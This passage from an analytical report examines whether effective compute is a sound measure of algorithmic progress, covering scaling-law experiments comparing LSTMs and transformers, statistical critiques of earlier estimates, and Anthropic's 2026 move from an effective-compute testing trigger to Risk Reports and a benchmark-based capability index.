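Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the results support their classification, since the first two changes did harm in the smaller model but almost none in the larger one. But the gains that were supposed to be independent of size also fell sharply, from a combined 3.48 to 1.80, when the model slightly more than doubled in size.

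The distinction between the two kinds of advance is useful, but this experiment is poor evidence about which changes belong to which kind. It tested only two model sizes, too close together to establish a trend, and most runs ended long before the models had finished learning. The method also counts every step as the same amount of compute, although sparse attention is designed to reduce the compute per step on long passages. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the plain design, 3.418 against 3.542, which is hard to reconcile with a gain below 1.

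### LSTMs and transformers at many sizes

In a more thorough test, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 million to 20.5 million on the same web text with the same tokenizer. For each design, they searched for the best learning rate at 11 sizes and fitted a rule to predict it at the other sizes. The final experiments took three days on eight chips.

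The reducible loss of a modern transformer fell with an exponent of 0.093, and that of the LSTM with 0.067. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much at a lower loss. By the formula above, these exponents make the multiplier grow as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in C.

They also trained an older style of transformer by undoing four later improvements. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one. With those two exponents, the multiplier would grow only about 1.8-fold over a millionfold rise in compute. An older optimizer also made little difference to the slope. In these experiments, the gain from moving to transformers depended strongly on scale, while the gain from the later refinements hardly did.

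To measure the refinements separately, Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older one. Each figure is the extra compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3:

- **Normalization before each block of calculations instead of after it:** 1.87 times.
- **The AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent:** 1.67 times.
- **Rotary embeddings instead of the original position encoding:** 1.44 times.
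- **A newer activation function, the non-linear step inside each layer:** 1.17 times.
- **Different learning-rate schedules:** less than 1.05 times.

Multiplying such gains overstated their combined effect. Together with the move from LSTMs to the older transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. For the four changes between the older and the modern transformer, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain was 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component may do worse in a modern model than it did with the components it was designed to work with. If so, removing components one at a time would exaggerate the value of each.

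The size of this effect is uncertain. The figures of 7.9 and 1.33 come from fitted curves, while comparing individual training runs gives 5.9 and 2.7. By the second method, the four changes fall only moderately short of 3.55. Sanderson and colleagues, who added changes to a plain model instead of removing them from a modern one, also saw little shortfall. In their smaller model, the three separate gains multiply to about 3.65, and the measured gain from all three together was 3.48.

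### Reconstructing a decade of progress

In the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues calculated a 22,000-fold gain from a trend in published results. Gundlach and colleagues found a far smaller gain in small models. They multiplied their measured gain of 7.9 by estimates from other research: 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers. The product was about 76, or 1/290 of Ho and colleagues' estimate.

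They then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, a compute budget they take as typical of 2023, and multiplied three gains:

- **LSTMs to transformers:** 352.
- **A better split between parameters and text:** 3.7.
- **All scale-invariant changes:** 2.6.

Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360-fold, equivalent to 2.1-fold growth a year from 2012 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the first two gains make up 88% of the total, and the transformer alone makes up 72%.

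The second gain is calculated rather than measured by experiment. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most additional compute into parameters, so that a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla study later found that the two should grow about equally. Assuming the Chinchilla formula is correct, Gundlach and colleagues derive how much compute a developer wastes by following the older rule. Their formula gives a multiplier of about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, 1.0 at 10¹⁹, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 46 at 10²⁵. The multiplier falls before it rises because the older rule gives nearly the right split around 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so comparing the two rules only at that scale would have shown no difference.

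The total of 3,360 is far less certain than the fits behind it. The 95% confidence intervals on the exponents are at most ±0.001, but they do not cover mistakes in tuning or a change in slope beyond the tested range. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25%, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the curve's coefficient fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The first range is more sensible because the second also moves the curve away from the measured losses. The abstract they published with the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026 gives a total of 6,930, about twice the later figure of 3,360.

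The reconstructed gain of 3,360 is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 calculated by Ho and colleagues. Including the estimated factors of 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers, which the reconstruction leaves out, would raise it to about 16,000. But Ho and colleagues' total covers only the nine years from 2014. At the 2.83-fold yearly growth that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to their work, eleven years would give about 93,000, so agreement within a factor of a few is partly luck. The finding that small models gained much less than large ones is better supported. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

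### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The curves are extrapolated from about 10¹⁷ FLOPs to 1.3 × 10²², a factor of roughly 100,000. By comparison, Chen and colleagues checked their curve at eight times the largest compute in the fit. Nobody has trained an LSTM with 10²² FLOPs to see whether the slope holds.

The LSTM may also have been a weak reference. Gundlach and colleagues used one layer because two layers did worse at every size they tried. They found little published guidance on scaling up LSTMs, and acknowledge that a thorough search for better settings might narrow the gap or even change the slope. Their training method also traced errors back through only 32 tokens, which is a common way to save memory but makes long-range patterns harder to learn.

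The passages were all 128 tokens long, which probably also favoured the LSTM, because transformers had little chance to benefit from their better use of distant tokens. The transformer's lead therefore seems real, even though the figure of 352 could easily be wrong by a large factor.

The curves are also relevant to Larsen's warning that an LSTM reference could turn a modest improvement into a million-fold gain. With the published exponents, an LSTM would need a million times as much compute to match a transformer trained with very roughly 10²⁸ FLOPs. That is about ten times the compute associated with leading models in 2026, so his example is more plausible than it looks if the curves hold over another six orders of magnitude.

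### A statistical objection to the 22,000-fold figure

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that the regression behind the older estimate may be biased even if every gain is scale-invariant. Ho and colleagues assumed that methods improve steadily over time, so that all developers in a given year have equally good ones. In reality, some developers have better methods than others, and each decides how much compute and text to use after seeing how well its methods work.

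Suppose a developer with excellent methods leads the market with a modest amount of text, while a competitor with worse methods uses far more text to keep up. The additional text then appears to help very little in the published results. The regression calculates the rate of progress by dividing the benefit of a later year by the benefit of more text, so if it underestimates the benefit of more text, it overestimates progress.

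The regression could instead underestimate progress if the developers with the most text also have the best methods, because it would then attribute some of the methods' effect to text. Whitfill considers the direction of the bias hard to know in advance, but notes that experiments that keep the method fixed give an exponent for text of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If selection bias explains the whole difference, Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress about ninefold.

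If the rate were overstated ninefold, the halving time would be about six years instead of eight months. Because the gains compound, the 22,000-fold gain over nine years would shrink to about threefold. That seems too small, since Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain in tiny models, where progress was slowest. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first-pass estimate and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

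Whitfill also simulated the problem using the real dataset sizes and years, with true progress set at 45% a year. The regression gave an estimate of only 16.5% a year when the hidden quality of the methods had a correlation of 0.5 with the amount of text, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These figures depend on how much methods are assumed to vary, but they are a reason for experiments in which the researcher, rather than the market, decides how much compute each method gets. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments do this, so they avoid the bias, but they use much smaller models.

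Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reaches a similar judgement about the published estimates as a group. Relaxing some of their statistical assumptions could change the estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and much of the measured gain may come from better data instead of better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses benchmark scores to place models on a common capability scale, could not analyse scale-dependence because its data contained too few suitable starting models across different amounts of compute.

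### Two rates of progress from the same models

When exponents differ, the choice of reference affects how fast progress appears to be, as well as how large. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise alike. The compute multiplier of the newest model grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against dense transformers.

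In this example, the first multiplier grows only because the models move to scales where LSTMs are further behind, not because anyone invents a better method. If training compute rises fourfold a year, the published exponents imply that the multiplier against LSTMs grows 1.5-fold to 1.7-fold a year, depending on which model's compute is counted. A forecaster who saw only that figure might conclude that researchers were discovering better methods every year. A company measured against an old reference can therefore appear to make rapid algorithmic progress indefinitely, even if its newest method is no better than last year's.

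The 0% figure depends on mixture-of-experts designs having the same twofold advantage at every scale, which later evidence makes doubtful. Tian and colleagues predicted that one such design would have a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOPs and that the gain would grow with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites another study that estimated a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOPs. If these gains are real, progress measured against dense transformers would be above zero, but two reference models with different scaling exponents would still give different rates of progress.

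Scale-dependence is a much smaller problem for a testing trigger than for totals that span a change of architecture, such as the gains since 2012. Suppose a company's new model is a fourfold improvement on its last when measured on the modern transformer's curve. The same improvement is about 4.3-fold on the older transformer's curve and almost sevenfold on the LSTM's. The company would therefore start its tests at nearly the same point with any reasonably similar transformer as its reference.

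It also complicates Anthropic's estimate that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year. If much of the efficiency gain appears only because models are getting larger, slower growth in compute would reduce both the compute and efficiency factors in that estimate.

### Whether later changes are scale-invariant

How much this matters in future depends on whether today's changes to transformers alter the exponent. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a follow-up by the lead researcher, Gundlach, supports the view that most do not. It analyses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss in the shortest time. Starting from the original GPT-2 and holding the data constant, Gundlach estimates that the compute required fell by a factor of 1.61 a year from 2019 to 2026, close to the 1.58 a year that the earlier experiments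 implied at about 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

The two estimates match less closely when compared over the same years. The 1.58 covers 2012 to 2023, which includes the arrival of the transformer. For 2019 to 2023, the years both estimates cover, the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85 and the competition implies 6.77. Gundlach suspects that entrants tailored their methods to the benchmark and that his experiments missed some real improvements.

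The competition is more informative about scale. The same improvements helped models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters by similar amounts, with slightly larger gains for the smaller models. Some of the improvements, such as a particular learning-rate adjustment, work at only one size. These do not fit the formula, because their benefit neither stays constant nor follows a power of compute.

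Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, offer a theoretical reason to expect constant multipliers. They argue that current large language models share the same scaling exponents whatever their architecture or data, and that improvements change only the coefficients. In their account, loss has three reducible parts. The first is inversely proportional to the cube root of training time, because of how models convert scores into probabilities. The second is inversely proportional to the network's width, because a narrow network has to store many concepts in overlapping form. The third is inversely proportional to the number of layers, because the layers make similar corrections whose errors average out. When compute is split optimally between model size and training time, reducible loss then falls in inverse proportion to the sixth root of compute, an exponent of one-sixth.

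If this is right, p and q are equal for every design in the class, and the multiplier is (a/b)⁶ at all scales, so one good experiment would be enough to measure it. A change that lowers the coefficient by 10% would give a compute multiplier of about 1.9.

Liu and Gore show that their formula fits three families of published models, but they call universality a hypothesis that still needs verification. Their predicted exponent of 0.167 is close to the 0.154 from the Chinchilla study and well above the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured. They expect the formula to hold for large, well-trained models, so tiny ones may not have reached the final slope. That would be another reason to distrust the long extrapolation to 2023. The theory describes transformers, so it does not contradict the LSTM result.

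The clearest evidence against fixed scaling exponents comes from Chen and colleagues, who measured a widening advantage for transformers that grow deeper during training. They checked the fitted curve with a 7.4-billion-parameter model, whose benchmark results also agreed with predictions from the smaller runs. It scored about the same as the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with roughly a twentieth of the compute, but the comparison is loose because the training data differed. If other teams confirm the change in slope, exponents vary even among transformers.

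A change can also become less useful at larger scale. Forethought cites a study in which removing low-quality text helped at small compute budgets but did harm at large ones. Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems works better in larger models, since a model must occasionally solve a problem before training can reward the solution. No one has measured a compute multiplier for this kind of training at several scales. The fitted exponents apply only to pretraining loss, and reasoning training may follow a different pattern.

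Forethought concludes that if past gains depended on growing compute, progress under a cap on the size of training runs should be slower, and the cap should last longer. Proposals for such caps often assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, so that a cap alone would soon fail. As a rough illustration, at the 1.58-fold yearly rate estimated for 10¹⁸ FLOPs, a tenfold saving takes about five years, compared with about two at threefold. But Forethought adds that large budgets may open up methods nobody could have found at smaller ones, so past rates at 10¹⁸ FLOPs are an unreliable guide to a cap at 10²⁴ FLOPs.

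### The case for using effective compute anyway

Some researchers kept using effective compute although they knew about these problems. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the world economy, uses it as the main input to AI development. In the model, investment buys chips, research raises hardware and software efficiency, and the resulting effective compute determines which tasks AI can automate.

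The paper concedes several limits:

- **Scale:** an invention might save a factor of 2 in a model with 10⁵ parameters and 10 in one with 10¹⁵.
- **Kind of progress:** some methods make existing abilities cheaper, while others make new ones possible, and a single number cannot distinguish them.
- **Order of operations:** some calculations have to wait for others to finish, so adding chips does not always speed up training.
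- **Data:** a shortage of good training data could slow progress even if compute is plentiful.

In the example for scale, the multiplier changes more slowly than it did in the experiments. If text grows in proportion to parameters, going from 10⁵ to 10¹⁵ parameters raises compute, C, by a factor of 10²⁰. A fivefold change in the multiplier over that range corresponds to about C^0.035, compared with C^0.28 for LSTMs and transformers.

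Epoch AI gives three reasons for accepting these limits. First, scaling laws predict performance well from compute, and few other factors seem to rival compute adjusted for better software. Second, several studies using different data had found that the compute needed for a given result halves about once a year. Third, AI companies used the measure in their own planning, and Epoch AI cites Anthropic's scaling policy as an example.

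The first reason is strong for a long-run economic model. Such a model covers many orders of magnitude of compute and has other inputs that are at least as uncertain, so a few-fold error in effective compute may hardly change its results. The second reason is weaker, because the studies of language models and images either assume a steady trend or measure only one target. The third reason shows only that companies found the idea convenient.

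The simplification matters most when compute stops growing. GATE lets users explore taxes on hardware that slow the expansion of compute, but software research in the model still raises the value of every operation by the same factor, however small the training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this standard approach misspecified, citing Gundlach and colleagues. In the standard version, capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. The paper contrasts it with an extreme alternative:

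capability = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. In the standard version, that last step would increase capability tenfold again.

The evidence does not establish anything as extreme as this alternative, and the past may not predict what researchers would do if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large models because they expected compute to keep increasing. With fixed compute, they would have more reason to look for improvements that work at the scale they already had.

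## 2026: what replaced the effective-compute trigger

In February 2026, Anthropic stopped using effective compute to decide when its models needed new safety tests. It now assesses its deployed models together every three to six months, and publishes an extra analysis when it judges a new model "significantly more capable". The policy now uses the idea of effective compute only in an example of what it would mean for AI progress to double in speed. Anthropic began measuring that speed with a capability index, which combines benchmark scores and needs no reference architecture.

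### Risk Reports instead of a fourfold trigger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. In earlier versions, the company committed to keeping the risk from its models acceptably low, whatever its competitors did. It now separates the steps it will take alone from those it recommends to the whole industry, and no longer makes a general promise to pause if its safeguards aren't ready.

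The main replacement for the old testing schedule is the Risk Report. Each report covers every model that Anthropic offers to the public. It also covers internal models that could pose significant further risks, including any that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic describes each model's test results and safeguards, and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Between reports, two events require an additional published analysis:

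- Anthropic releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any in the most recent Risk Report.
- Anthropic determines that an internal model poses enough additional risk to belong in a Risk Report. It then has 30 days to publish.

Anthropic's policy no longer includes the fourfold trigger or the 1x rule, which required the company to pause training if a new model caught up with one that needed better security. The term "effective compute" now appears only in the changelog entry for version 2.0.

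Anthropic does not define "significantly more capable". In version 2.0, the similar phrase "notably more capable" meant a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of post-training improvements. Anthropic could compare its measurements with the fourfold figure. Under the new wording, if a model improves a lot at coding but hardly at all at biology, Anthropic has to decide case by case whether the improvement is significant.

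The vaguer wording has the advantage of covering improvements from any source. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made substantial gains in reasoning and mathematics without reaching either of the old triggers. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could count such gains even if they came entirely from post-training.

More importantly, the new rules apply to models already in use. Under version 1.0, Anthropic also had to test models during training, so it could strengthen security before they became dangerous. Version 3.0 sets no testing points during training. Anthropic may still test then, but the policy requires an analysis only once it has deployed the model, publicly or internally.

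### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gives no reason for dropping the fourfold trigger in the policy or the accompanying announcement. GovAI's review of version 3.0 does not list the trigger's removal among the changes. Anthropic does give reasons for the rewrite as a whole. It argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace, and that it could not meet the strictest security requirements without help from governments.

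It also found that tests often failed to show whether a model had passed a threshold, which is more relevant to the trigger. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use them to argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Longer studies, such as a large laboratory trial, give better evidence, but more powerful models are available before they finish.

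Karnofsky, who helped devise responsible scaling policies in 2023 and led the development of the new version, gives his own account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, but more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single "risk line" that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious danger but late enough to persuade others to act.

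The original trigger and its sixfold buffer depended on such a line existing. If the company can't tell from a test which side of the line a model is on, measuring effective compute more precisely won't help much. This could explain why Anthropic dropped the trigger. It is a weaker argument against having any fixed testing points, because an inconclusive test can still be a reason for caution, as it was in May 2025.

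Karnofsky also argues that the old policy distorted the company's judgement. Anthropic could have had to pause for years if it declared that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds, so it had a reason to conclude that the model had not. He expects staff to describe risks more honestly when a finding no longer has such drastic consequences.

Some readers of his post objected that a commitment means little if the company can change it whenever it becomes inconvenient. The new wording makes this problem worse in one respect, because Anthropic can now decide that an improvement must be larger to count as "significant" without amending the policy. Under the old rule, it would have had to break the rule or publicly amend it to avoid a test after a fourfold rise in effective compute. GovAI was at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive, mainly because Risk Reports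 give the public more information. It still notes that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out.

### Later revisions and legal duties

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, changing the extra analysis among other things. In version 3.0, the company compared a new public model with those in the most recent Risk Report. By version 3.4, it compared the new model with every model whose main risks it had publicly analysed, including in the system cards it publishes with new models (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026)).

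This change could let a series of moderate improvements avoid the rule. Suppose Anthropic releases three models, each somewhat better than the last, and voluntarily analyses the risks of each in a system card. Each new model is then compared only with the one before it, so none might count as significantly more capable, even though the third is far ahead of the first. Version 2.0 prevented this by measuring from the last comprehensive assessment. The regular Risk Reports limit the problem, since Anthropic has to reassess all its public models at least every six months.

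Version 3.4 also lets Anthropic choose a cut-off date for those reports up to 30 days before publication. The company says it wants the reports to be more thorough than system cards, and that including last-minute developments made this harder.

Anthropic's new schedule resembles some legal duties. GovAI compares the contents of a Risk Report with the quarterly reports on catastrophic risk required by California's SB 53 and the "Safety and Security Reports" under the EU's Code of Practice. The Code spells out what the AI Act requires of developers of general-purpose models. A commenter on Karnofsky's post quotes another part of the Code, which allows developers to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. The fourfold rule, by contrast, determined when to test a model.

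### Doubling the speed of progress

Anthropic kept its threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A model would reach the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic omitted its earlier calculation, which had put average growth in effective compute at 35x a year and the threshold at 1,000x.

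Anthropic says that readers found this unclear. A model might double the rate at which AI capabilities improve, or it might only double the productivity of researchers. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, the company explained that it meant the first. It would consider the threshold met in either of two cases:

1. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
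2. Aggregate AI capabilities were improving, or it expected them to improve, at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI. It also had to be plausible that automated research was responsible for much of the difference and could lead to even greater acceleration.

In a footnote, Anthropic illustrates the second case with effective compute, which it calls "effective scaleup". If training compute grows 3x and algorithms become 3x more efficient in a normal year, the effective scaleup is 3 × 3 = 9x. Progress at double speed fits two normal years into one, so the effective scaleup for that year is 9 × 9 = 81x.

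If compute still grew only 3x, efficiency would have to rise 27x, equal to three years of normal progress in algorithms, to reach the 81x.

Doubling researchers' productivity would probably fall well short of this. Anthropic points out that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. Researchers also need computing power to test promising ideas at scale, and new ideas may become harder to find.

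The figures of 9x and 81x are only an example, and Anthropic names no reference model or test for them. A company using 81x as an actual limit would face all the difficulties of the earlier 1,000x threshold. It would also have to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe directly.

Version 3.4 narrowed the second case. Capabilities must now improve at twice the rate expected without AI's help, and also at twice the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Suppose that fastest rate was 12 points a year on some measure of capability, and that progress would since have slowed to 6 without AI's help but is still 12 with it. Progress is then double the expected rate, so it could have met the threshold in version 3.1. Version 3.4 would require 24 points a year.

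Anthropic argues that if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, progress may continue at a steady pace. That fits the threshold's purpose of detecting the start of rapid self-improvement. But in the example, AI accounts for half of all progress, so the company could come to rely heavily on AI to do its research without meeting the second part of the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

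### How the capability index works

Until 2026, Anthropic could rule out dangerous acceleration by showing that a model failed at tasks that take an expert a few hours. But Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, made language-model training code run 52 times as fast on average. Anthropic equates a speed-up of more than 4 times with four to eight hours of expert work. Anthropic concluded in the model's system card that these tasks could no longer show that a model was below the threshold.

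It therefore introduced a way to measure the speed of progress from benchmark scores, adapted from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI calculates this index by the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics used to design exams. A student who answers hard questions correctly has probably learned more than one who answers only easy ones, even if they took different exams. Its models estimate the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together, on one scale.

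Here the models are the students and the benchmarks are the questions. A common form of the equation is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how steeply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores.

The following invented example uses a steepness of 0.1 for both benchmarks:

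| Model's capability | Score on a benchmark of difficulty 120 | Score on a benchmark of difficulty 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 88% | 27% |
| 150 | 95% | 50% |
| 160 | 98% | 73% |

The harder benchmark separates the two best models by 23 percentage points, and the easier one by 3. A model that scores near the top of the easier benchmark could have almost any high capability, because a small error in its score corresponds to a large error in C. Anthropic's estimate of Mythos Preview's capability was uncertain for this reason, since most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for the model.

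The fit does not need a score for every model on every benchmark. Anthropic used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Only a few models and benchmarks link Epoch AI's data to Anthropic's, so Anthropic warns against comparing its scores with Epoch AI's.

The scale is arbitrary. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty leaves every predicted score the same, and so does doubling them all and halving the steepness. A model with a capability of 160 is therefore not twice as capable as one with 80, and a single capability value is meaningful only in comparison with others.

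### The slope ratio

To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots its models' scores against time. It uses each model's best-scoring configuration and leaves out any model that did not beat all its predecessors. It then picks a breakpoint date and fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means the index rose twice as fast after the breakpoint.

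The ratio doesn't depend on the units of the capability score. If Anthropic doubled every score, both slopes would double and the ratio would stay the same. But the ratio would change if part of the scale were stretched more than the rest, which could happen if the hardest benchmarks measured a skill at which the newest model was unusually strong.

For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models Anthropic used as the breakpoint. The two ends of the range were:

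| Breakpoint | Earlier rise, points a year | Later rise, points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The earlier slopes are almost the same, so nearly all of the disagreement comes from the later ones. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only two months after Opus 4.6 came out, so an error of 2 points in one score could change the slope by about 12 points a year, which is most of the normal rate. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the gain would have been spread over three months and the slope would have been a third lower.

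Anthropic checked the result by repeating the fit with groups of benchmarks and models removed. It also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it first appeared. The company considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview's lead larger or smaller. It used the benchmarks its staff already tracked, but recognised that this was also a selection.

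The evidence that progress sped up is therefore fairly good, but the ratio is a poor estimate of how much. The range includes 2, the value that matters for the policy, so whether the speed appears to have doubled can depend on the choice of breakpoint.

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached the research threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The main reason was not the index. Staff had used the model extensively in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The company gives four reasons for thinking that the rise in the index did not mean AI had doubled the speed of progress:

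- The gains it could identify came from human research. It interviewed the people involved, who said that earlier models had given them no significant help.
- The index reflects the work that went into building Mythos Preview. Any acceleration caused by Mythos Preview itself would appear only in later models.
- Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive on average, but overall progress rises by much less than individual productivity.
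- Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution shrank when Anthropic investigated them.

The first reason would be decisive if outsiders could verify it. Anthropic calls it the most direct evidence but the hardest to support in public, because the research details are sensitive, though it gave external reviewers more information. The second reason is sound, but it exposes a weakness in using the index as a warning, because the models responsible have been in use for months by the time a slope shows that AI has accelerated research.

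The third depends on how much a productivity gain speeds up overall progress, which is disputed. Anthropic estimates that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain of about 40x, roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a true 4x gain would speed up progress about 1.75-fold, which is close to the threshold.

We can compare these estimates by assuming that the speed of progress equals productivity raised to a fixed power. If it takes a 40x productivity gain to double the speed, the power is about 0.19, and a 4x gain would speed up progress only 1.3-fold. Greenblatt's estimate implies a power of about 0.40, so a 5.6x gain would be enough to double the speed. The 4x figure is itself weak evidence, since it comes from an informal poll of staff who chose to respond. Anthropic's conclusion may be right, but the survey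 supports it less than the difference between 4x and 40x suggests.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, gave some reason to think that Mythos Preview was an exception. Anthropic released it nine days after announcing Mythos Preview and applied the same method, fitting a line through its earlier record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, within the margin of error, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. At that rate, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend, which is easier to interpret than a slope ratio of 4.3.

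Opus 4.7 did not change the slope ratio, because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and Anthropic counts only models that set a new record. It is also weak evidence about Mythos Preview's effect on research. The two models appeared so close together that, even if staff had been using Mythos Preview for a while before its announcement, it had little time to help develop Opus 4.7.

### The index compared with effective compute

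Anthropic uses the index as evidence about the speed of progress and has not made it a testing trigger. It does, however, answer some of the objections to effective compute. In 2024, Larsen had proposed basing triggers directly on a benchmark score. An index makes this more practical, because new benchmarks can join the scale as models master the old ones. The two measures differ in several ways:

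| | Effective compute | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test | Loss on selected text | Hundreds of benchmarks |
| Unit | FLOPs of the reference model | Arbitrary points |
| What the calculation needs | A reference model and its scaling law | Models with scores on overlapping benchmarks |
| Post-training gains | Missed if the test is pretraining loss | Included |
| Weakness at the frontier | Relies on extrapolating the reference's curve | Too few hard benchmarks |
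| Use during training | Quick to measure | Harder, since an unfinished model may do poorly on benchmarks for irrelevant reasons |

The index's main advantage is that it needs no reference architecture. Evaluators don't have to estimate how an LSTM would perform with 10²⁵ FLOPs, or decide whether two architectures have the same scaling exponent. They can run the same tests on a reasoning model and an ordinary one, whatever their designs.

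Both measures depend on a baseline. Effective compute uses a reference model, and the slope ratio uses the period with which Anthropic compares recent progress. Although the slope ratio needs no reference architecture, its value depends on the period chosen, and changing the breakpoint more than doubled the ratio for Mythos Preview.

The choice of tests affects both measures, but in different ways. One unusual result has less influence on an index that combines hundreds of benchmarks. But if half of them test coding, a model that improves only at coding will score higher on the index, as if it had become more capable in general. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks are private, so outsiders can apply the method to public scores but can't reproduce the company's figures.

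The index also can't show whether an improvement came from a larger training run, better algorithms or more reinforcement learning. With effective compute, the multiplier shows how much of the gain came from better methods. Some observers suspected that Anthropic had used much more compute for Mythos Preview than for its predecessors. If so, the slope could have risen without any change in the pace of research, and the company would need its training records to check whether that had happened.

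The two measures show progress doubling at the same point only if the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. If a 9x effective scaleup adds 15 points everywhere on the scale, an 81x scaleup adds 30, so a year at double speed has a slope ratio of 2. But if a 9x scaleup adds 15 points for older models and 20 for newer ones, the ratio reaches 2 after a scaleup of only about 27x. Anthropic has not published a conversion between the two measures, so its 81x example and its slope ratio remain separate descriptions of the same threshold.
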